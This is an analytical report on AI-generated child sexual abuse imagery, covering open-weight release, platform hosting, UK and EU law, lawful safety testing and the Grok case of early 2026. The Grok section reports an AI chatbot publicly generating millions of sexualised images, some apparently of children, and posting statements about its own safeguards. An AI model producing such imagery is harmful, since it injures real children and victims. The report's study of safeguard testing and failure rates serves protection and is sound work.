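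## What safeguards can do once a model can be downloaded

A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot enforce its checks on copies that other people run. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering the training data doesn't stop someone who has the parameters either.

On one view, prevention then has to come from developers' decisions about what to release, from the platforms that host models for download, and from criminal law. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how offenders adapt off-the-shelf models to make them better at producing abuse imagery, sometimes of a particular child, and sell the results to other offenders at a significant profit. The buyers don't need the skills to adapt a model themselves. IWF found an anonymous web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims.

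### Deciding what to release

The developer of an open-weight model has to get its safeguards right before releasing it, because fixing the model or withdrawing the official download later does not change the copies people already have.

This is a reason to release models in stages. A developer can run a new model as a hosted service for some months and see how people try to misuse it before deciding whether to publish the parameters. It can also publish a version with fewer abilities, such as one that makes still images but not video, or give the parameters only to organisations it has vetted, much as OpenAI restricts access to its new CSAM classifier. Testing before release helps too, although the law limits who may test for abuse imagery.

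Holding back a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available, so the benefit depends on what abilities its release would add. IWF's video count rose from 13 to 3,443 in the same year that several video models became openly available. The factsheet calls this a 26,385% increase, which is so large because the count started at 13. The timing is consistent with these releases giving offenders an ability they had lacked, but it isn't proof, because new hosted video generators also appeared that year.

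If that reading is right, the few decisions to release a model with a new ability matter most. Releasing another still-image model of similar quality to existing ones would change much less. A policy of restraint would have to hold in every country, because a single developer can supply the whole world. Models already in circulation would remain available but become outdated. According to the factsheet, AI-generated videos improved dramatically in 2025 alone, so withholding later models could still limit how realistic the imagery becomes.

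### The case for open release

Researchers can study a published model directly, including the flaws in its safeguards. With a hosted service, they see only what the operator allows, and the operator may change the model during a study. Open release therefore makes some of a developer's safety claims easier to check, at least with lawful proxy tests. By contrast, Thorn collected companies' accounts of their pre-release work, but these were not audited.

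Open release also helps competition, because a small company or a university can build on a published model without depending on one of the few firms that can afford to train their own. It helps privacy too, because people who run a model on their own computer don't have to send pictures to anyone. A hospital working with medical images and a parent retouching family photographs both have good reason to want that. Unfortunately, this privacy also prevents oversight, because nobody else sees the request.

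Most uses of these models are probably lawful, though nobody can count them, so there is good reason not to treat everyone who downloads one as a suspect. The prevalence of lawful use is a weaker reason to publish every model, because a small share of users can severely harm particular children.

The research and competition arguments are stronger, but developers could meet them without publishing every ability. Vetted access would keep much of the research benefit, and a model that couldn't produce sexual content would suit most businesses, if developers could build one that stayed that way. A compromise on privacy is harder to find because the privacy benefit depends on ordinary people having the model.

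### What hosting platforms remove

People usually get open-weight models from hosting platforms, which also store versions that users have adapted. A platform can delete a model made for abuse and ban the person who uploaded it, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Companies that accepted Thorn's principles in 2024 promised to minimise their hosting of other people's models that generate abuse material, and to have clear rules against such models.

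There seems to be no independent estimate of how many of these models the platforms miss. Removal counts wouldn't provide one because, like counts of reports to NCMEC, they depend on how hard each company looks. The web page with links to models of 128 victims shows that some of this material stays available, but not how much of it is on mainstream platforms.

Part of the difficulty is recognising such a model. Its description may reveal what it is for. Otherwise, someone would have to run it to see what it produces, which could itself be a crime. Hash matching does not help, because it detects known pictures and a model consists of parameters.

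For that reason, recent British rules on abuse imagery may do little about models. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Ofcom, the communications regulator, has extended hash matching to more sites. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the department responsible for digital policy, announces that platforms must remove users as soon as they share such material. Some services where users share content must also register with the National Crime Agency and report the abuse content they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. A platform could apparently comply with all of these rules and still store a model built to produce more abuse imagery.

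### The British offence on image generators

The UK has tried to close that gap with criminal law. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse imagery was already illegal there, but according to the factsheet, the models adapted to produce it were not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can apply to a website as well as a downloaded file.

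The offence covers companies as well as individuals, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a director or manager who consents to a company's offence or connives in it also commits the offence. The Scottish version covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, while the others also cover some drawings and cartoons.

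The law's reach depends on the words "made or adapted for use for creating". Many general-purpose models could produce abuse imagery, but their developers did not make them for that use. The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. The offence contains no explicit exemption for developers, so their protection depends on how courts interpret a model's purpose. On the government's reading, the offence would cover people who adapt a capable general-purpose model for abuse, but not the company that published it expecting some people to do so.

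Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. The Act is more lenient with hosting platforms, which commit no offence if they didn't know what a user's file was when it was uploaded and remove it promptly on finding out. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to act on complaints but very little reason to search for generators, since a platform that doesn't search may never learn that it is hosting one. The Act sets no deadline for "promptly", although it requires the removal of intimate images within 48 hours, according to Osborne Clarke.

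A separate offence in the Act carries up to ten years in prison for people who run, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. It could apply to the organisers of a site devoted to trading these models, but would not apply to a mainstream platform that was only careless.

Enforcement will be difficult even with good laws. When people run models at home, there is no operator to report them, so police have to find them in other ways, such as by tracing a seller. The generator offence extends to British nationals and companies acting abroad, but a foreign supplier with no ties to the UK would be hard to prosecute.

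### Whether the offence is in force

The Act containing the generator offence became law on 29 April 2026, but there is no clear public confirmation that police can use the offence yet. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, only certain provisions took effect on 29 June and the rest would follow in stages. Under section 255, a UK government minister chooses the starting date for England and Wales, while the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice choose theirs.

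In late August, the official online text still marked the generator offence as "prospective" in all parts of the UK, meaning that it was not in force. By mid-October, the government had made at least three sets of regulations bringing parts of the Act into force. Powell's *MOJ circular* (2026) reported in November that four other sections were in force, but the notice it summarised dealt with particular offences and wasn't a complete list. As of early December, the generator offence is best described as enacted but not confirmed to be in force.

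A separate offence, easily confused with this one, covers "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on that law, published in October. The start of the nudification offence would not mean that the offence on child abuse image generators has also started.

### Do hosted safeguards still matter?

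When a hosted service refuses a request, the user can look for a model without safeguards. If every such user found one, safeguards on hosted services would only move the abuse elsewhere.

The value of a service's safeguards therefore depends on how many of the people they block give up. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people could each get a banned image from an unprotected service, and that safeguards stop 950 of them. If a fifth of those 950 succeed elsewhere, the number who get an image falls from 1,000 to 240, but if nine-tenths succeed, it falls only to 905. There seem to be no public data on the real share of blocked people who succeed elsewhere.

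It is probably lower for casual misuse. The Youth Justice Legal Centre, or YJLC, a British source of legal advice on children in the justice system, summarises guidance on the cases that practitioners generally meet. Some involve pupils who make fake nude images of classmates, and others involve offenders who use a fake sexual image to blackmail a child. A teenager acting on impulse with a familiar app may well stop when it refuses, and is unlikely to set up a model at home. A blackmailer has more reason to persist. (Practitioners' experience can't give the share of each kind of offending, because cases with a known victim are more likely to reach them.)

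Casual users don't always need to run a model themselves, because they can use the unprotected websites that IWF found. One company's refusal does less good when such a site is easy to reach, so action against those sites makes other companies' safeguards more useful.

Hosted safeguards also matter because a popular service may have hundreds of millions of users, who need no special equipment or skill to use it. If the service dropped its checks, all of them would be able to produce this imagery, including people who would never have looked for a way to do so.

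A refusal from a hosted service does little more than delay determined offenders, some of whom already buy and sell adapted models. The service may still help catch those who try it first, because an operator that notices the attempt can report it.

Counting images can understate what hosted safeguards achieve. Suppose 800 casual users would make one image each and 200 determined offenders would make 500 each. Stopping every casual user would reduce the number of people making abuse imagery by 80% but the number of images by less than 1%. It would also protect 800 real children if each casual user would have targeted a different classmate.

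## What the Grok case shows

The best-documented case of casual misuse on a popular hosted service involves Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own account on X, Musk's social network, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result for everyone to see. Around New Year 2026 it made sexualised images of real people there on a huge scale, and some of the images appeared to show children. Because they were public, outsiders could count them, which is rarely possible with an AI image service. (xAI and X now belong to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and xAI has since changed its name.)

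### From launch to restriction

The image-editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine. Two days later Musk posted a picture of himself that Grok had made, and interest rose sharply. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

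In early January, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The chatbot wrote the post, and a chatbot doesn't necessarily know what safeguards it has, but some coverage treated the post as an admission by xAI.

X's first restriction, on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. Paying users could still make the same kinds of images, however. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

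In the week after that announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely stopped making the images X had singled out but still made some milder images of women. The new rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private.

X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of Grok's output, and 29 were still public on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

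Grok's behaviour later in the year is less clear. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images of adults still on the platform. In September, the New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published investigations of abuse material on X, but news sites' summaries of them conflicted. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, wrote that Grok was still generating banned content. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian article from the same day, said that X had reined Grok in but still couldn't control what its users posted. These are different failures, because the second is evidence about X's moderation rather than the image generator.

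### How many of the images showed children

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. They judged 12,995 to be sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up, this gave about 3 million sexualised images, of which 23,338 showed children, according to the study's table as reproduced by The Decoder.

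The estimate of 23,338 is imprecise because it is based on only 101 images. For a category this rare, the count typically varies between random samples of the same size by about its square root, which here is 10, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The sample is therefore consistent with about 81 to 121 such images in every 20,000, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in total. The estimate for all sexualised images has a margin of only about 1% because it is based on nearly 13,000 examples.

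That range covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that the researchers sorted every sampled image correctly, and they used an AI tool to help. Mistakes matter far more for a rare category than for a common one, as with the false alarms on hosted services. If the tool had wrongly put one in every 1,000 of the other images into the child category, about 20 of the 101 would be errors and the estimate would fall to about 18,700. If it had made no false alarms but missed a fifth of the true cases, the estimate would rise to about 29,000. (Both error rates are invented.)

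A spokesperson for the organisation described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Human review should have removed many false alarms, except where age was hard to judge. But if the reviewers looked only at images the tool had flagged, they couldn't have found the ones it missed.

According to Engadget, the study's definition of "sexualised" covered realistic pictures of people in sexual positions, as well as people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An image can fit that definition without meeting a country's legal definition of CSAM. Many of the 101 may well meet a legal definition, and an altered picture of a real child can do serious harm even if it doesn't. The study didn't measure how many were illegal.

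Other writers have dropped these qualifications. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that users generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but that figure is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and it covers a broader category than the legal term CSAM. It would also be wrong to compare 23,338 with the 8,029 AI-generated items that the IWF identified in 2025 and conclude that Grok made three times as many abuse images in 11 days, because the IWF counted a narrower category, realistic child sexual abuse.

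The estimate could also understate what Grok made in total, because it leaves out the app and the website. The researchers did not examine the requests, so they couldn't separate altered photographs of real children from pictures of invented ones.

### Why the other analyses gave different numbers

Two other groups analysed Grok's public images at about the same time. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January, while the surge was still under way. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

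| | Images examined | Main result | Result for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 65% sexualised, showing people of any age or sex | 0.5% sexualised and probably showing a child |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | No separate count |

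The 2% figure from AI Forensics covers everyone whom Google's Gemini model classified as looking 18 or younger, whatever the picture showed. It is not an estimate of sexualised images of children, because it includes ordinary pictures of children and some of people who are legally adults. The 0.5% figure is compatible with it, since the sexualised images should be a subset of all the images that show children.

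The figures for women are similar. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which works out at about 43% of all the images. That is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues called a conservative estimate. The 65% figure is higher at least partly because it also includes men and children.

Because the three analyses agree on the overall scale, it is hard to dismiss as one campaign group's error, although all three relied on AI tools that may make some of the same mistakes. Their agreement provides much less support for the number of sexualised images of children, which only the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated.

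### Who is to blame, according to the company and its accusers

When X tightened its rules in January, it said it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation". Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences", according to Masnick of the technology site Techdirt. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had generated CSAM with Grok. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the first such case.

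The company took the same position in a November statement to the Associated Press, quoted in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). The company said that the material "has no place on X or in Grok" and that people who try to create it should face prosecution, and it promised to keep working with the authorities.

Several groups of plaintiffs blame the company instead. Three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action in March, alleging, among other things, that abusers turned one girl's school photographs into illegal sexual material (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). By July, a class action against xAI and Stability AI had gained new plaintiffs, who say that people used the companies' tools to make explicit images of them as children (Huo, 2026, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake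 child sexual abuse material*). The city of Baltimore has sued xAI under its consumer-protection law.

Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* summarises another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI reused Grok's abusive images to train it further. If this is true, xAI was adding abuse material to its training data while other developers were trying to filter it out.

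On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and related companies under their own consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" for producing nudity, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). It also accuses them of falsely telling consumers they were safe from such abuse. Virginia seeks $2,500 in damages for each wilful violation, and both states want better safeguards on Grok. The states' allegations remain unproven, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026).

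A user can commit a crime with a product whose maker took too little care, and a court could hold both responsible. Prosecution may discourage future offenders, but it happens after the image is made, so it can't replace a check that would have blocked the image.

### What regulators have found so far

Regulators acted quickly at first. The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and asked for an explanation by 9 January, a deadline X met, according to RTTNews. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January, then ordered xAI to stop the creation and spread of the images. On 23 January, 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI with similar demands. Barmann reported in November that there had been no news of the Californian investigation since January.

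The British case is still open and covers X as a platform where users might encounter illegal content. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the law limited what Ofcom could do about standalone chatbots. The investigation can therefore examine what Grok posted on X, but probably not what people made privately in the Grok app.

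On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content such as pornography (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal content, so it remains in the case. Ofcom had found gaps in the age checks meant to keep children from seeing pornography on X, but these were unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed them.

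As of that update, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law. It said it aimed to publish more before the end of the year. The maximum fine is the greater of £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue. Ofcom also announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March, in which its staff would use accounts and devices it controlled. The October update includes no results from that audit.

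The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle treats the outcome as undecided in an article of 3 December, published when a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

Vergnolle also examined X's three annual risk reports under the Act and found that none of them assessed Grok. One described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a "low risk item" and judged the existing controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. It is unclear whether the Commission will accept that reading of the law. A report written before the editing feature launched couldn't have described the surge, but a risk assessment is meant to consider such risks in advance.

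None of these cases is likely to establish how often Grok's safeguards fail. The regulators will decide whether X met its legal duties, and the American courts will decide whether the companies misled consumers or are liable for harm. They could all rule against X without establishing how many requests for abuse imagery Grok refused.

### What follows for other services

The Grok case mainly shows how a widely available image editor behaves when its default protections are weak or absent. People sometimes cite it as proof that AI safeguards don't work, but it seems that most users just asked for the images and didn't have to defeat serious safeguards. They made their requests in public, in enormous numbers, days after the feature launched, and it is very unlikely that more than a small share of them had any special skill.

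Virginia's central allegation, that the companies removed safeguards that are standard elsewhere, counts against the broader conclusion. If that is true, Grok's failure is little evidence about services that kept them. The case would be worse news for other companies if Grok had the usual safeguards and they failed anyway. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That suggests a lack of effort, but it doesn't establish which safeguards were running in December.

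Even the evidence that Grok's safeguards were weak is indirect, because calculating a failure rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of images. AI Forensics examined 50,000 requests along with the images, but its main findings don't include how many requests Grok refused.

The 0.5% of Grok's images that were sexualised and probably showed children is also not directly comparable with the results of OpenAI's tests. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, 0.9% of the images broke some rule and got past the checks, but OpenAI used prompts designed to make its system fail. Grok's figure comes from everything that people asked its public account to make. A similar percentage on ordinary traffic would mean far worse protection.

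The case supports the claim that many casual users would probably have stopped at a refusal. Software that makes fake sexual images existed long before Grok, but most people would have had to look for it. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with one of the largest forums for such material, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The comparison is rough because images are much easier to make than videos, but it suggests that many people will make such images when a familiar app makes it easy and a famous person draws attention to it.

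The case also shows that control over a hosted service helps only if the operator uses it. xAI could have checked requests and results before the launch. When X imposed limits, they applied to everyone who used the Grok account. The drop in images after 8 January is consistent with such limits working, although some of it may have been due to fading novelty. No published count shows whether sexualised images of children also fell.

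X seems to have dealt with offenders somewhat better than it prevented offenses. Masnick reports that police have arrested a number of people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases because X reported them to NCMEC. At least some users who got past the safeguards were therefore caught, which is part of what the second meaning of "reliable" requires, but nobody outside the company knows what share were.

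The case provides almost no evidence about how well a service with strong safeguards would withstand someone determined to get around them. No similar mass of images appeared from the other large image services that winter, which is weak evidence in their favour. But those services usually return an image only to the person who asked for it, so if one of them had failed just as badly, outsiders would have had no public account to sample.

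## Who may lawfully test the safeguards, and what a test can show

Most image services don't post their results in public as Grok did. To find out how often such a service produces sexual imagery of minors, an outsider would have to request it repeatedly and count how often the service complied. In many countries that is a crime, whatever the motive, which is a large part of why there is so little public evidence.

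### How a safety test can become a crime

A tester who requests a banned image can break the law even if the safeguard refuses, because trying to make such an image can itself be an offence. If the safeguard fails, which is the result a test most needs to find, the tester breaks the law more clearly by making and possessing CSAM.

The British Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote to another peer that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce sexual imagery of minors, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed (*Crime and Policing Bill*, Hanson, 2025). The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, made the stronger claim that developers "can't carry out safety testing on AI models".

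The law allows some testing of safeguards. A company can measure how often its checks block harmless pictures without producing anything illegal. It can also have a classifier tested on confirmed abuse images that an organisation such as NCMEC already holds lawfully. The legal problem arises when someone runs the whole system on banned requests to see what it produces, which is the test that would show how often the safeguards miss. The law doesn't fully explain the lack of published results, though, since OpenAI says that it runs evaluations involving minors and chooses not to publish the results.

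### The British testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a senior UK minister, make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The section covers testing whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create banned material, and whether a technology could be used that way even if its developer never intended it.

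The first kind could help hosting platforms. Someone may have to run a suspicious model to find out what it is for, and an authorised body could do that for the platforms.

The Act doesn't specify which people or organisations can qualify, but the government has named AI developers and child-protection charities such as the IWF as candidates. The defence can cover making, possessing and distributing indecent images of children, and possessing an image generator built for abuse. It can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. An earlier version of the Bill allowed tests only to investigate child abuse image generators, according to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament. According to Hanson's letter, the wider version also lets testers check for other kinds of help with abuse, such as advice on grooming.

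The regulations will set most of the conditions. They can let ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers fees. They can also create offences, punishable by a fine, for breaking the rules. Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in the House of Lords, according to the official record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government also said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to work out how to protect sensitive data, keep illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers who have to see them.

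Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, so ministers may now make the regulations, but both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. There is no clear public sign that Parliament has approved one or that ministers have authorised anyone. Unless they have, a British developer or charity that ran such a test today would face much the same legal risk as before the Act.

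Ofcom and the intelligence agencies already have their own defences to the new generator offence, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act also gives a defence to anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A private tester would be unwise to rely on this defence, because they would have to prove it in court after being charged.

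### Should testing be compulsory?

Child-protection groups welcomed the defence but objected that nobody has to use it. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025), Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, said testing "cannot be optional" and asked for a legal duty on developers. The IWF wants developers to be required to test every system before release, and sees a dedicated AI Bill as the best way to do this.

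Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the Bill that would have made providers of online services assess how likely it was that someone could use their service to create abuse images. She called the government's measure "permission, not obligation", according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. The amendment's text, in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, gave providers already regulated under the Online Safety Act two working days to tell Ofcom about any risk they found. Kidron also wanted companies to deal with a risk within 14 days. The government opposed the amendment, and the Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

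The government instead offered a power to act later. The Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, including risk assessment, to AI services. They must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations by then.

The campaigners have a good point about who will volunteer for testing. Developers that expect to do well have good reason to invite testers, but operators of sites with no safeguards don't, so results from volunteers would make the industry look safer than it is. A duty to assess risk wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a company can write an assessment without testing anything. X's risk reports rated the spread of CSAM on the platform as low risk and didn't assess Grok.

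If every developer had to run these tests itself, each would need staff and computers to handle newly made abuse imagery, and each could leak it. Requiring developers to submit their systems to a few authorised bodies would probably be safer.

Those bodies would need access to the models as well as legal protection, and the testing defence doesn't oblige companies to grant access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to get access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims among the gaps in British AI regulation. The report is about AI in general, but both gaps matter for testing these safeguards.

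### The United States and the European Union

A British authorisation protects a tester only from prosecution in the UK. Most of the largest developers are American, so a company might have to run the test in the UK, with the images and everyone who handles them staying there.

By the end of 2025, Congress had not created a general counterpart to the British defence. Federal law bans making or possessing sexual images of real children. It also covers computer-made images that are indistinguishable from real ones or that show an identifiable child. A narrow defence exists for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It might protect a person who finds an image by accident, but not a tester who deliberately makes hundreds. Companies also have some legal protection when they report material to NCMEC, but reporting material is a different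 act from creating it.

American courts have held that the Constitution protects some wholly invented imagery if it isn't obscene. Testers can't safely rely on this protection, because they can't know in advance what a model will produce, and the result might be obscene or resemble a real child.

EU law leaves more room. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse tells member states to punish people who produce or possess this material "without right". Its preamble explains that countries may allow a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, and may let authorities possess material to prevent or investigate crime. That would seem to allow a country to authorise safety testing, but the directive doesn't mention AI and doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Permission has to come from national law, so a tester who works in several countries may need it in each of them. (The European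 Commission proposed a replacement directive in 2024. Any allowance for testing in a new directive would also have to pass into national law.)

### Testing with a harmless stand-in

Researchers who can't test with the banned material can use a proxy test, which replaces it with something lawful that should behave similarly. Creţu and colleagues, for example, used a picture of a child wearing glasses. Developers' tests on adult sexual content are also proxies when people cite them as evidence about children.

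A proxy test is more useful the more closely it resembles the real case, but that resemblance is hard to check without the real case. In an invented example, a service's sexual-content check misses 2% of adult sexual images, and its age check misses 3% of children in ordinary photographs. Multiplying these rates suggests that 0.06% of sexual images of children would get past both checks. But an age check trained mostly on ordinary photographs may do worse on sexual images. If it missed 30% of those that the first check let through, the true figure would be 0.6%, ten times higher, and neither lawful test would reveal the difference.

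A developer can also test a model's harmless abilities separately, checking whether it draws convincing children in everyday scenes and whether it produces sexual images of adults. If it does both, the developer should assume that it can combine them, since Kale and colleagues showed that image models combine features they learned separately. If it clearly can't do one of them, the combination should be much harder. The test requests can still fail to bring out an ability the model has, and someone with the parameters may be able to train a missing ability back in.

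This kind of check is most useful for open-weight models, where the model's ability matters most because users can remove the safeguards around it. It is less useful for hosted services, where the model may well have the ability and what matters is how often the operator's safeguards stop it.

Direct testing by an authorised body would show how often a service's safeguards fail, but it would also create abuse images. The worse the safeguards are, the more images the test creates. If a service fails on 20% of attempts, a test of 3,000 attempts creates about 600. Testers can limit this by stopping as soon as the answer is clear enough. Ten failures in the first 50 attempts would put the failure rate between about 11% and 33%, which is enough to say that the service isn't safe.

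### What a clean test leaves open

No run of refusals can prove that a system never fails, but a longer run rules out more.

If a system fails at a rate *p* and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the highest failure rate that is still reasonably possible after *n* attempts with no failures.

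| Attempts with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Abuse images per million banned requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So even 3,000 refusals in a row are compatible with 1,000 abuse images for every million banned requests, and no row of the table reaches a rate of zero.

Even these limits are too generous in practice, because they apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Offenders look for whatever the testers missed, and when one of them finds a weakness, others can use it. The result also applies only to the system as tested, and the operator may replace the model or adjust a filter the following week.

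In some areas of computing, engineers can avoid this problem by proving mathematically that a program never behaves in a certain way. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the behavior, and nobody can write one for "looks under 18".

A single safeguard failure doesn't show whether an ordinary user would have encountered it, or whether the operator would have closed the account long before. To learn that, a tester has to record how many attempts the failure took and what the operator did in the meantime.

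### What a published result should state

Companies, charities and journalists will go on publishing test results, and many of them will be hard to compare. A credible result should give readers at least the following:

- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the developer could block or edit the findings. A company's own test can be honest and careful, but readers should know that it is one.
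- Which version of the system the testers used, on what dates, and with which safeguards running. A test of the model alone says little about the service, and the reverse is also true.
- How hard the testers tried: the number of people, hours and attempts, how skilled they were, and whether the operator's usual account suspensions applied to them.
- The miss rate and the false-alarm rate, with the numbers behind them. A service could reach a miss rate of zero by refusing every request. The report also has to say what each percentage is a share of, since the same 27 images in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 came to either 3.9% or 0.9%.
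- What the testers left out for safety, and who has seen it. The requests that worked should stay out of the public version, but the developer needs them to repair the fault, and a regulator may need them to check the claim.

A published result might read like this invented example. Over four weeks in March, a university team paid by a regulator made 6,000 attempts on a named version of a service, with all its safeguards on and account suspensions off. Twelve attempts produced a banned image, a miss rate of 0.2%, with a plausible range of about 0.1% to 0.35%. The service also refused 150 of 5,000 lawful requests, or 3%. The team gave its methods only to the developer and the regulator, and the developer had no say over what the team published. These details would not help an offender, so safety is a poor reason to publish less.

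### For readers without legal authority

Nobody should test these safeguards without explicit legal authority. Good intentions, a research position or a plan to tell the company afterwards may be no defence. If an AI service unexpectedly produces a sexual image of a minor, the user should not repeat the request to confirm the result.

Anyone who comes across suspected abuse imagery, whether or not it looks AI-generated, should report it to a hotline and leave the investigation to its staff. It is best to note the web address and not to download, screenshot or forward the image, since copying it can be an offence even for someone who intends to report it. People in the UK can report anonymously through the Internet Watch Foundation's website, and people in the United States can use NCMEC's CyberTipline. The international network INHOPE lists hotlines in other countries. If a child may be in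 immediate danger, anyone reporting should call the police first.

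## What the law now asks of developers

Since 2 December 2026, a company can break EU law by offering an image generator without adequate safeguards against CSAM, even if it never wanted anyone to make such material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this rule in July as Article 5(1)(bb) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. British and American duties mostly concern images that already exist, though Britain also has an offence covering image generators made to produce CSAM.

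### What the European ban covers

The ban applies to anyone who places a prohibited system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Its definition of the banned material comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and includes realistic images of children who don't exist. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that the Act applies directly in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that offer their systems there. The ban on systems should therefore apply even in member states that haven't outlawed AI-generated abuse imagery.

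An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it sets out to produce the material. The Act's rules for users also exclude personal, non-professional use, so making abuse imagery at home is mainly a matter for the criminal law.

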